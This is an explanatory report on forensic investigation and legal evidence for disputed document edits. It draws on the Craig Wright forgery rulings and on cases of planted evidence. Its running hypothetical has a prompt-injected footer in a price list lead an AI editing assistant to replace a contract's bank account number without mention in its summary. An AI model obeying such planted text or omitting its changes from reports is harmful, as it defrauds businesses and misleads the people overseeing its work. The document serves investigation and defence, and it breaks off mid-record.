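Grammarly can leave its own timestamp in a Word document, and that timestamp can remain after someone resets the clock and saves the file again.

In one file, the creation and last-saved dates were less than two days apart, in November 2002, but the total editing time was recorded as 4,287,839,314 minutes, or more than 8,000 years. Software often stores a negative number in a form that looks like a huge positive one. The figure read as a negative number is −7,127,982 minutes, or about minus thirteen and a half years. A Grammarly timestamp in the file, from 2 June 2016, was 7,127,922 minutes after the last-saved date, which differs from that figure by exactly one hour if the minus sign is ignored.

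Mellor concluded that the user had created the file with the clock set to 2002, then opened it with the clock at 2016 and edited it using Grammarly. The user then noticed the wrong date and set the clock back to 2002. An hour of editing could explain the small difference. COPA could not pursue this file as a separate forgery because the judge had limited the number of allegations, but both sides' experts agreed that someone had manipulated the last-saved date.

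Wright argued that opening an old document on a company network could insert a new Grammarly timestamp without anyone editing the text. His own experts rejected this. Two drafts recovered from the BDO image were even harder to explain, because both had a Grammarly timestamp of 12 September 2023 at 07:38:30.244, and Wright said he found the drive three days later, on 15 September.

### Formats with less metadata

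All but one of the new documents that COPA challenged as forgeries were in formats with little or no internal metadata, such as RTF and plain LaTeX files. (LaTeX is a typesetting system that mixes text with formatting commands.) Wright's original disclosure had contained no document of this kind. Mellor inferred that Wright had learned the risks of metadata from Madden's first report and changed formats in response.

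This could have worked if Wright had kept the files only on his own computer. But he edited some of them in Overleaf, which keeps a history online. Wright said this metadata did not exist, and he disclosed it only after COPA applied to the court again.

The history showed that Wright created `main.tex`, his supposed source for the Bitcoin paper, as a blank document on 19 November 2023. He made at least 211 edits by 1 December and more than 150 afterwards. He created a second file, `E-Cash-main.tex`, on 24 November at 17:09. More than 700 lines were added to it 11 seconds later, followed by seven edits in the next few minutes.

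A 700-line block shows only that Wright pasted or imported the text, which could have been old. He said the files were "living" documents that he had corrected over the years and used for demonstrations to his lawyers. But he could not produce an older version with the same code, and the files used LaTeX packages that were not available in 2009. Both sides' experts also agreed that the real Bitcoin paper was written in a different program, OpenOffice 2.4. An animation of the Overleaf history showed Wright fixing the spacing line by line, and Mellor accepted that it showed part of the forgery in real time.

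### Why the judge rejected the intruder

By the time of the trial, Wright accepted that someone had tampered with documents on the BDO image. He blamed Christen Ager-Hanssen, a former executive of the Bitcoin company nChain, or an associate. Madden agreed that a hacker who had installed the right malware could have controlled Wright's computer and reached any drive connected to it. The court therefore had to decide whether this had happened.

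Wright changed his account of the opportunity an intruder would have had. In a witness statement, he said he had connected the drive only to check that it worked. Under cross-examination, he said he had left it connected for days, which would have given an intruder time. Mellor found this implausible from someone who claimed expertise in computer security and knew that the other side would examine the drive's history closely.

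The intruder would also have needed remarkable luck to choose and alter every document that Wright later selected as supporting his claim. The drive contained a huge number of files, and Wright said he had not yet looked through it. If the intruder had invented the documents instead, Wright should not have recognized them as his own work. Wright studied the documents closely enough to help his lawyers prepare a detailed schedule, but did not notice any changes.

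The intruder's supposed motive was also hard to reconcile with the method. Someone trying to discredit Wright would have had to add references from the wrong decade, remove them and delete the drafts. The plan would have worked only if Madden later got access to the drive, which Wright had resisted, and recovered those drafts. Some of the files were ready three days before Wright said he had found the drive.

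The main evidence for the hack was a set of images that Ager-Hanssen had posted online. They were photographs of a laptop's screen, though Wright called them screenshots. An intruder who controlled the computer could have taken screenshots. Photographs fitted better with COPA's explanation that Wright had shown Ager-Hanssen the files in September, while the two were still working together. Mellor called the intruder theory "literally incredible" and found that Wright was responsible for all the forgeries.

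### Blaming the software

Wright mostly blamed his complicated computer systems for the problems with his original documents. Some of these explanations were reasonable. Mellor accepted that disconnecting from a remote session while a document was open could produce a very long editing time, and took into account that copying a file can give it a creation date later than its last change.

But each explanation covered only some of the traces. A copying command could change the dates Windows kept about a file, but not the dates inside it. One document had creation and last-saved dates 2,594 minutes apart, less than two days, but an editing time of 83,165 minutes, almost 58 days. A long remote session might explain the gap between the dates, but probably not an editing time more than 30 times as long.

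The timing of Wright's explanations also counted against him. When COPA asked which operating systems he had used, he called the question irrelevant. He made his systems central to his defence only after Madden's report, and he never found an independent expert to support him. He also complained that Madden had not examined the original computers, although he had refused to provide images of them.

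Mellor wrote that "this case might look very different" if there had been only one or two disputed documents and the only evidence had been unexpected timestamps, fonts or software versions. Once he had found many forgeries, those findings supported others for which there was less evidence. This reasoning works only if the evidence for the first findings is sufficient by itself, since otherwise one weak suspicion could justify the next. Mellor also said that finding several genuine documents would have given Wright's explanations more weight.

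When a manager blames an AI assistant for an edit, an investigator should take that defence more seriously than if the manager had blamed remote-access software. Remote-access software does not normally write new paragraphs, but assistants sometimes make unrequested changes, such as replacing an account number that nobody mentioned. The transcript may show whether the assistant did so in this case.

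### Cases in which the evidence supports planting

In 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf reported an alleged 2003 plot by army officers to overthrow the government, known as Sledgehammer. The main evidence was a set of documents on CDs. Examiners from the US forensic firm Arsenal Consulting at first found nothing wrong with the version of Word that had created them. According to Boston University, one of the examiners then found a reference to the typeface Calibri at the lowest level of the files. She spent weeks questioning Microsoft staff and testing old versions of Office, and established that Microsoft had not released Calibri to the public until 2007.

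According to the Chelsea Record, 71 Word and Excel files referred to later fonts, and nine PowerPoint files referred to a kind of XML that did not exist in 2003. *New evidence of forgery in the Sledgehammer case* (2012), from the defence website Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler, explains that the forgers had saved the files in an older Office format, but traces of the newer software survived. Arsenal concluded that nobody could have made the two main CDs before mid-2006.

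The courts took years to accept this. In October 2013 an appeals court upheld 237 convictions (Daily Sabah, *Appeals court rules unanimously on 237 defendants for attempted coup*, 2013). The Constitutional Court ruled in June 2014 that the handling of the digital data had violated the defendants' rights. At the retrial, even the prosecutor called the data fake, and the court acquitted all 236 defendants on 31 March 2015 (Hürriyet Daily News, *236 acquitted in Balyoz coup case*). In its detailed ruling that May, the court found that all the main evidence was fake and described how someone could have planted it (Hürriyet Daily News, *Evidence in Turkey's landmark coup case was fake, court says*).

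Those acquittals are final for the defendants whose cases prosecutors did not appeal. Turkish Minute reports that prosecutors appealed seven acquittals, including retired general Çetin Doğan's. Yargıtay, Turkey's highest criminal appeals court, then issued a reversal in *balyoz davasi bozma karari* (2021). Reversing an acquittal does not in itself show that the CDs are genuine, because prosecutors may have other evidence.

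In the Odatv case, police arrested journalists from a Turkish news website in 2011 after finding incriminating documents on its computers. One of them, Barış Pehlivan, spent 19 months in jail. IBTimes UK's *Turkish journalist Baris Pehlivan jailed for terrorism was framed by hackers* describes Arsenal Consulting's finding that, days before his arrest, someone had removed the hard drive from his computer, copied the documents onto it and put it back. Arsenal's *Turkish Journalists Acquitted After Six Years on Trial* warns examiners that, when the stakes are high enough, a forger may have changed every relevant timestamp.

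An Istanbul court unanimously acquitted all 13 defendants on 12 April 2017 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Court acquits all 13 suspects in Turkey's controversial OdaTV case*). The court cited a lack of evidence and ordered an inquiry into the people who had played a role in the arrests, according to Daily Sabah's *All acquitted in sham FETÖ trial on news website* (2017). An acquittal for lack of evidence is weaker support for planting than the explicit finding in the Sledgehammer retrial.

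Indian police seized the activist Rona Wilson's laptop on 17 April 2018 in the Bhima Koregaon case, in which they accused activists of links to banned Maoist groups. Arsenal, working for the defence, reported that an attacker had used the remote-control program NetWire to plant ten incriminating letters on the laptop. According to The Wire, Arsenal decrypted complete or partial NetWire logs from 57 days, which showed Wilson's browsing, passwords and emails. On the laptop of another defendant, Surendra Gadling, Arsenal traced NetWire to an email from February 2016 and identified 14 documents that the program had delivered to a hidden folder (The Register (2021)).

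A second security firm, SentinelOne, found that the attackers had many unrelated targets and were still active in 2022, according to The Times of India's *Did hacker-for-hire mercenary gangs target Bhima Koregaon-16?*. These findings make it harder to argue that the defendants invented the intruder after their arrest, but they don't show who planted the letters.

India's National Investigation Agency, which is prosecuting the case, rejects Arsenal's findings as a "distortion of facts", according to ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect's laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims*. The Bombay High Court granted Wilson bail in January 2025 because of his long detention without trial, and did not decide whether anyone had planted the letters.

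### Five tests for the intruder defence

A font newer than a document's stated date proves that someone forged the document, but not who did it. Wright's files and the Sledgehammer CDs both contained traces of software newer than their stated dates. Wright had forged the documents he relied on, whereas the court in the Sledgehammer case cleared the people whom the documents incriminated. Asking who benefits from a document helps to distinguish such cases, but a clever forger can exploit that too. These cases suggest five more reliable tests, which also work for the supplier agreement.

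| Test | What to check for clause 9 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent clocks | Times from the assistant's vendor, both companies' email servers and the bank | Several records may copy the time from one wrong clock |
| Account identifiers | The user, device and session behind tool call 17 | The assistant and an intruder can both appear as the manager |
| Traces of the intrusion | An unfamiliar sign-in, malware, altered settings or planted text | Malware may be present without having caused this edit |
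| Opportunity | Who could change the price list before 2 March, or send the request on 3 March | Many people may have had access |
| Several indicators agreeing | Whether separate systems support the same sequence of events | Repeated copies of one record look like agreement |

The two cases differ most clearly on the third test. Arsenal could connect particular documents on Gadling's laptop to the program that delivered them, whereas Wright had only a general claim of hacking, which the photographs he relied on did not support. A missing trace is still weak evidence on its own, so investigators should ask what records this kind of intrusion normally leaves and whether they survive.

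An attacker using prompt injection can plant a sentence in the price list without signing in to the wholesaler's systems, so the device, account and session will all look normal. The main trace may be the planted sentence in the transcript. Anyone who could change the price list before the supplier's email arrived had the opportunity to plant it. Even if a clean sign-in log rules out a stolen password, the manager may still be innocent.

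### Who answers for an injected change

Investigators may find evidence beyond the transcript that proves an outsider planted the footer with the new account number. The attacker, the manager, the wholesaler and the vendor could then each face a claim. Few courts have considered an edit like this one, so most of the law comes from related disputes.

The attacker is unlikely to have a defence just because they deceived software instead of a person. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, someone can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds without human intervention. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who cause an unauthorized act as well as those who perform it directly. But prosecutors would have to prove what the attacker intended, and a footer that says "Payment account for all agreements" could be an innocent mistake by the supplier. The holder of account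 58830162 is the obvious lead, although fraudsters often use other people's accounts. The money may be gone even if the police find the attacker.

Arguably, the manager became responsible for the edits by accepting them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official commentary, this includes acts by the person's electronic agent, meaning a software tool. The Act may therefore bind the wholesaler to the agreement the manager sent, but that does not show that the manager was careless.

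But a person can be blamed for a click that gave them little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people who take the blame when an automated system fails. Here, the assistant made about forty edits and left clause 9 out of its summary. The manager would bear much more responsibility if the screen had displayed the changed account number and company rules had required a phone call to confirm it.

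**The wholesaler.** A company that uses software has a weak argument that the software alone is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A wholesaler sued there could therefore still offer a transcript containing planted text as evidence.

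Legal scholars disagree about how much existing rules can achieve. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that, because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards such as reasonable care. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that the incentives, monitoring and penalties employers use to manage human agents may work badly for software that makes opaque decisions at great speed. For the wholesaler, reasonable care could mean preventing the assistant from changing bank details at all, which is easier than supervising each edit.

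The supplier might also share the loss if the attacker had used its email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to tell the buyer to send payment elsewhere. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which side could have better prevented the fraud. The supplier could reply that the wholesaler's assistant changed a contract that had contained the right account number. The wholesaler would answer that the supplier signed that contract too.

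Recovering the money from the bank may be difficult. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), a US company followed fake emails and sent more than $550,000 meant for a supplier to a fraudster's account. An appeals court overturned the award against the credit union that received the money, because the credit union could rely on the account number unless it actually knew that the name did not match.

The argument for holding the vendor responsible is that its product should not follow instructions contained in a price list. Courts have begun to let some claims against AI companies proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother after her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app could go forward. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court allowed a claim that a vendor of hiring software had acted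 as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let applicants pursue age-discrimination claims as a group.

Neither ruling fits the supplier case well. *Garcia* concerned a death, whereas product-liability law in many US states does not cover purely financial losses between businesses. *Mobley* depended on discrimination laws that extend an employer's duties to its agents. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim under it, not companies. The wholesaler would probably have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may limit damages.

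What the vendor knew at the time could matter to such a claim. Måløy reported his Copilot attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, three days after the manager's request. If the manager had been using Copilot, Microsoft could say it had not yet received that report. The wholesaler could reply that prompt injection had been a known problem for years, and ask what Microsoft had done about it before March.

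## Getting the reconstruction accepted in court

To use the timeline in a US federal lawsuit against the assistant's vendor, the wholesaler must show that each record behind it is genuine, satisfy the hearsay rule, and call an expert to interpret anything that requires specialist knowledge. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury decides how much of it to believe.

### Showing that a record is genuine

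Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. The administrator who exported the audit log can usually provide this by testifying about where the log came from. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can instead describe the system that made the record and show that it "produces an accurate result".

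Parties rarely take the second route. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them.

Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to provide a written certificate instead of testifying live. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as an audit log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the signer normally verifies by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the material.

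A court can reject a vague certificate. According to the essay, a Mississippi court rejected certificates for a UPS truck's tracking data because they didn't address the system's accuracy. The wholesaler's administrator can describe the export but not how Microsoft's servers create log entries, so the wholesaler may also need a certificate from Microsoft. A hash certificate can only show that the records haven't changed since they were collected.

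### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. The federal rules define a statement as something a person expresses, so courts generally don't treat automatic machine records as hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an appeals court held that coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, although a label typed by a person would have been.

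A session transcript contains both machine records and people's words. The time of tool call 17 is a machine record. The manager's request is a person's words, but the wholesaler would offer it to show what the assistant was asked to do, which doesn't depend on whether the words are true. The supplier's message that the invoice is unpaid would be hearsay if the wholesaler used it to prove non-payment.

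Rule 803(6), the business-records exception to the hearsay rule, admits records that a business made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice and from someone with knowledge, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. Comments that staff routinely typed into the version history might qualify, but a note the manager wrote five weeks later, after the dispute began, probably would not.

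The assistant's own statements fit these rules badly. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, and looks to hearsay law for the solution.

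### Expert evidence and the replay

An expert can give opinions under Rule 702 if the party calling them shows it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion is based on enough facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists accept it.

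The replay of the supplier case would depend almost entirely on this rule. An expert could compare the reruns with and without the footer and say that the footer made the edit more likely under the test conditions, but could not say that the assistant had obeyed an instruction. To apply that conclusion to 3 March, the expert would also have to show that the model version, files, memory and settings were close enough to the originals.

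The vendor will also ask about runs that the expert left out. Federal procedure requires a retained expert's report to disclose the facts and data the expert considered, so a failed pilot test could come out at trial. Setting the number of runs beforehand and keeping them all is safer.

| Evidence | Showing that it is genuine | Hearsay | Need for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Administrator's testimony or a 902(13) certificate | Automatic entries usually are not hearsay | Little for names and times; more for missing entries or an injection flag |
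| Version history | 902(13) for the list of versions, 902(14) for hashed copies | Contract terms usually are not hearsay, because the words themselves have legal effect; typed comments may be | None to compare two texts; more for rsids or a replayed editing log |
| Replay experiment | Testimony from the person who ran it | Usually not the main dispute | Almost always |

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is unclear whether it applies when a party offers AI output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements in that situation. The version published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments. In May 2026 the committee narrowed it to AI and added that the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert. The committee did not send the new version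 out for comment. The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the essay on Rule 901(b)(9).

Supporters of the rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

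The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, was among those critics. Others objected to the cost of experts and the breadth of the first draft. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association worried the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The Justice Department considered Rule 702 sufficient. According to U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness had searched for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none.

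The objection that the rule is too broad was a good one, and the revised draft only partly answers it. An entry recording that software saved a file at 09:21 is not an expert opinion, so the rule should not affect it. The rule could reasonably cover Copilot's `XPIADetected` flag, because the flag records a detector's inference that a file contains planted instructions. It should also cover a language model's report on who or what caused an edit. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges are to consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

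### The deepfake proposal

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence that a party says generative AI fabricated. The challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the disputed evidence would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text as well as images and recordings, so the vendor could use it to challenge a session transcript, which is often a plain text file that anyone could forge.

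The case for waiting is that courts have seen few such disputes. Of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey, 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Brinsa points out that a survey of challenges misses fakes that nobody noticed. The committee says it is preparing a draft now because technology changes faster than court rules.

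Daniel Capra, who drafts rules for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support the challenger's first step, including odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and known use of generative AI by the party offering the item. Courts would need to apply this list carefully in disputes over edited documents, because a script can leave an old modification date in a genuine contract, and the parties already agree that generative AI was used whenever they are arguing about an assistant's edit.

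The committee heard from technical experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. Neither draft is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### The English presumption about computers

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly. If the defence produces evidence that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a document produced by a computer to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and the presumption has applied since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*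 (2025) explains.

The Post Office cases show the danger of relying on faulty computer evidence in court. The Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls at branches, and courts convicted the subpostmasters who ran them of theft, fraud and false accounting. Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported number of convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing convictions in bulk.

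How much the presumption contributed is less clear. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It could still have mattered, because defendants had to find faults in a system that the Post Office controlled. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose known problems.

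Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on reform. It suggested that the reform cover evidence that software generates, such as accounts, but exclude emails, photographs and reports of data extracted from phones. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, replied that phone reports also depend on the accuracy of software. A Word file would pose the same difficulty, because people write the contract while software generates its dates and rsids.

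Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed reinstating section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, left a meeting with the minister expecting changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In the same debate, on 10 March, Baroness Kidron asked how people could prove a fault without access to the system that produced the evidence. The bill became law on 8 May. The presumption appears to remain in place, and the ministry still promises on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

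The presumption would help a prosecutor rely on an assistant's log, but it would provide little evidence about the edit itself, because an assistant can copy a fraudulent account number while the computer and all its software are running normally.

### Obtaining prompts and old versions

In a US civil case, each side can request relevant records that the other side possesses or controls, if the request is proportionate to the case. The wholesaler should ask for records by type, listing the prompts, tool calls and results, raw audit entries, the assistant's settings, and every version of the agreement between two dates, all in their original formats. A request for "all documents about clause 9" might produce only the final agreement.

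Links complicate such requests because an email may contain only the address of a file that has since changed. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a New York magistrate judge refused to treat every linked Google Drive document as an attachment, but said the plaintiffs could ask for particular documents. In the *StubHub* refund litigation, the company had agreed to produce linked files as attachments, but a California court relaxed the requirement after StubHub showed that it could not fully comply.

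The 2024 ruling in the *Uber* passenger-assault litigation is closer to the supplier case, because the plaintiffs wanted each document as it was when someone sent the link. The court required Uber to produce those versions where its tools made this feasible. For archived messages, which needed manual work, the plaintiffs could choose up to 200 links. A party that needs the price list as it stood at 09:13 on 3 March should therefore identify that file and time before the court limits the search.

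Courts also order AI companies to produce chats. In the copyright litigation that led to the OpenAI preservation order, the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Privacy concerns led to the removal of identifying details but did not prevent disclosure.

### Are chats with an assistant privileged?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Neither covers the manager's request to tidy headings. Later chats about the dispute are harder to classify, and two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results.

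Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. The FBI had seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). They were not protected because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms did not promise confidentiality, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff added that if they had, Claude might arguably have functioned like a professional assisting a lawyer.

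A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court had refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material prepared with ChatGPT. The kind of case partly explains the difference. The civil work-product rule covers documents that either a party or the party's lawyer prepares, and giving material to a software provider does not necessarily expose it to an opponent. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore rejects the claim that using AI automatically gives up privilege.

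If the wholesaler wants an AI assistant's help with the investigation, its lawyer should direct the work in writing and choose a business service with confidentiality terms. These steps may still not protect the chats from disclosure, and they won't protect the original session transcript, because sending an existing record to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

### When records are missing

Civil Rule 37(e), which governs sanctions for lost electronic data, applies if a party should have kept the data for expected or current litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure that harm. The judge can impose the most severe sanctions, such as telling the jury to assume that the data was unfavourable or deciding the case against the party, only after finding that the party intended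 to deprive its opponent of the data.

The wholesaler's duty to preserve evidence would probably begin by 7 April, when the supplier complained. Losing a version that SharePoint trimmed in March would not normally lead to sanctions, but the wholesaler would have more to explain if it left trimming on in May. Losing its copy of the price list might have no consequence if the same file was still in the supplier's sent mail.

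Once a company has a duty to preserve evidence, automatic deletion does not excuse losing it. In the *Google Play Store* antitrust litigation, Google let employees decide whether to preserve chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge found in 2023 that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to keep them out of the litigation, and later allowed the jury to infer that they were unfavourable to Google. A company that lets staff delete AI sessions during a dispute risks the same finding.

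### The assistant's explanation

Suppose the manager asks the assistant why it changed clause 9, and it answers that the footer caused the change. The vendor could fairly object that this answer is new text, not a record of the edit. At best, the assistant is interpreting the same transcript as the expert, but the expert can be cross-examined.

Even reasoning text written before an answer can omit what caused the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint, then looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but a court would need evidence about the model that edited clause 9. The removal test is much better evidence that the footer affected the edit.

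### What the other side will attack

The vendor's lawyer will probably begin with the seven minutes between tool call 17 and the saved agreement, and suggest that the call failed and the manager typed the number. A tool result reporting success would answer this, ideally with a version saved immediately afterwards. If the result is missing, the expert should say so before the lawyer does. If the product's logging has known faults, it is also risky to argue from a missing entry that something did not happen.

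A clock error could put the events in the wrong order. If someone misread local time as UTC, the resulting one-hour shift would put the call either before the 09:05 draft or after the 09:21 agreement. The expert should compare the assistant's clock with at least one outside record, such as the supplier's email as logged by both mail servers, and report any difference, even a few seconds.

Any break in the chain of custody gives the lawyer another reason to challenge the reconstruction, particularly if the manager reopened the chat before anyone exported it. To cover the period before the chat was collected, the wholesaler needs a copy it did not control, such as the vendor's own record of the session.

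An opposing lawyer may find untested tools the easiest to attack. Kumodocs is ten years old, and no one has published an error rate for using rsids to attribute a Word edit to an assistant. An expert who uses either should give the other side the files from the expert's own tests. If the expert used a language model to help read the logs, it may have named sources without support, as the models in Yun and colleagues' experiment often did, and a lawyer would need only one such mistake to challenge the expert's report.

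## What an editing tool should record

If the assistant never logged a tool result, nobody can recover it five weeks after the edit. The developers' logging choices, made long before the supplier complained, therefore largely determine what an investigation can prove. Developers can work out what to log from the findings an investigator has to produce: what changed, what caused the change, whether anyone authorized it and who is responsible.

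### From questions to fields

The tool should record the text before and after each edit, because saved versions are too coarse to show what each edit changed. It should also hash the document's text immediately before and after every tool call. If nobody else is editing, the hash after call 16 will match the hash before call 17. A mismatch means something else changed the text between the calls, perhaps the manager. The hashes also show whether a script run by the assistant changed the text, even if the tool can't see the script's individual edits. The tool should hash the text rather than the .docx file, because the file's hash can change with every save even if the text doesn't.

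To find the cause, an investigator needs everything the model received before the edit, as it arrived. The record should include each item's origin, since a file named "Price-list.docx" could come from the supplier's email or from a shared folder. Goli also wants the record to show whether an input influenced a decision, but the software around the model can't observe that. It can record that the input reached the model before the call and whether the input contains the new text. Testing for influence still requires reruns.

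Authorization depends on what the user requested, what the assistant had permission to do and what somebody approved, so the tool should store these separately. An approval is weak evidence without a record of what was on the screen. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that users learn to click "allow" without thinking when agents ask for permission too often. If someone accepts forty edits at once, the tool should record which ones it displayed.

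The record must distinguish the assistant from its user to help investigators decide who is responsible. The assistant therefore needs its own identity, linked to the user it is working for, as NIST recommends.

The last column of the table compares these fields with those that Microsoft documents for Copilot's audit record.

| Field | What to keep | Question it settles | Copilot's audit record |
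|---|---|---|---|
| User | Account, device and session | Whose session was it? | Account |
| Agent | Its own ID, and the user or agent it acted for | Did the assistant or a person make the edit? | Agent ID, name and version, where an agent was involved |
| Delegated authority | What the assistant could change, until when, and under which policy | Did it have permission? | Policy details if a policy blocked or restricted access |
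| Request | The user's exact words and the time | Did the user ask for this change? | Message ID only |
| Each item read | Name, version, origin, and hash of the text the model received | Could this item have supplied the new text or an instruction? | Names, IDs and an injection flag, but no hashes |
| Bindings | A table linking labels such as `in-2` to stored records | Which record did the assistant cite? | None |
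| Model and configuration | Model version; hashes of the instructions, memory, tools and settings | Can an expert recreate the conditions? | Model name and version; plugins |
| Tool call | The call as proposed, the call as executed, and the result | What did the assistant attempt, and did it work? | Type of access, and success or failure |
| Text before and after | A hash of each, and the changed words | What changed? | None |
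| Approval | Who approved what, when, and what the screen displayed | Did anyone knowingly accept this edit? | None |
| Time | A server's time and the device's own time | In what order did things happen? | Creation time, in UTC |

The server's clock matters because a user can change the clock on their own computer, as Wright did. Recording both the server's time and the computer's time also lets an examiner match the record to traces on the computer.

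*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list for agents in general. Each record covers the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, the action as executed, its effects, the material the agent read, the software versions and any delegation between agents. The approval field includes the prompt shown to the approver. The paper recommends a digital signature that ties the approver to that action, because anyone could type a name into a text field.

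Evidence of what happened can reasonably omit the model's reasoning, which varies between models, may contain private information, and may be something the provider forbids customers to log. But leaving it out deprives the investigator of a possible lead. A tool could keep whatever reasoning summary the provider allows, as long as it labels the summary as generated text.

Separate fields also make searching easier. In a simulated prompt injection, a keyword search of plain logs for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search of the matching field returned only the relevant entry. For delegated actions, the keyword search returned 13 entries, again with one relevant. The researchers designed both the failures and the questions, so it is uncertain how much separate fields would help in a real investigation.

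### A record for clause 9

This invented record covers tool call 17 in the supplier case. The hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "event": "call_17",
  "time": {"server": "2026-03-03T09:14:02.310Z", "device": "2026-03-03T09:14:02.655Z"},
  "user": {"account": "purchasing@wholesaler.example", "device": "PC-114", "session": "s-8841"},
  "agent": {"id": "contract-assistant-3", "acting_for": "purchasing@wholesaler.example"},
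  "authority": {"scope": "edit Packaging-agreement.docx", "expires": "2026-03-03T10:13:48Z",
                "policy": "document-edits-v12", "decision": "allow"},
  "request": {"time": "2026-03-03T09:13:48Z", "text": "sha256:7be1..."},
  "inputs": [
    {"id": "in-1", "name": "Packaging-agreement.docx", "origin": "user's files, saved 09:05",
     "text": "sha256:41c0..."},
    {"id": "in-2", "name": "Price-list.docx", "origin": "supplier's email, 2 March 16:20",
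     "text": "sha256:c95a..."}],
  "model": {"version": "example-model-2026-02-10", "configuration": "sha256:08fd..."},
  "tool_call": {"name": "replace_text", "place": "clause 9",
                "old": "20417735", "new": "58830162", "result": "success"},
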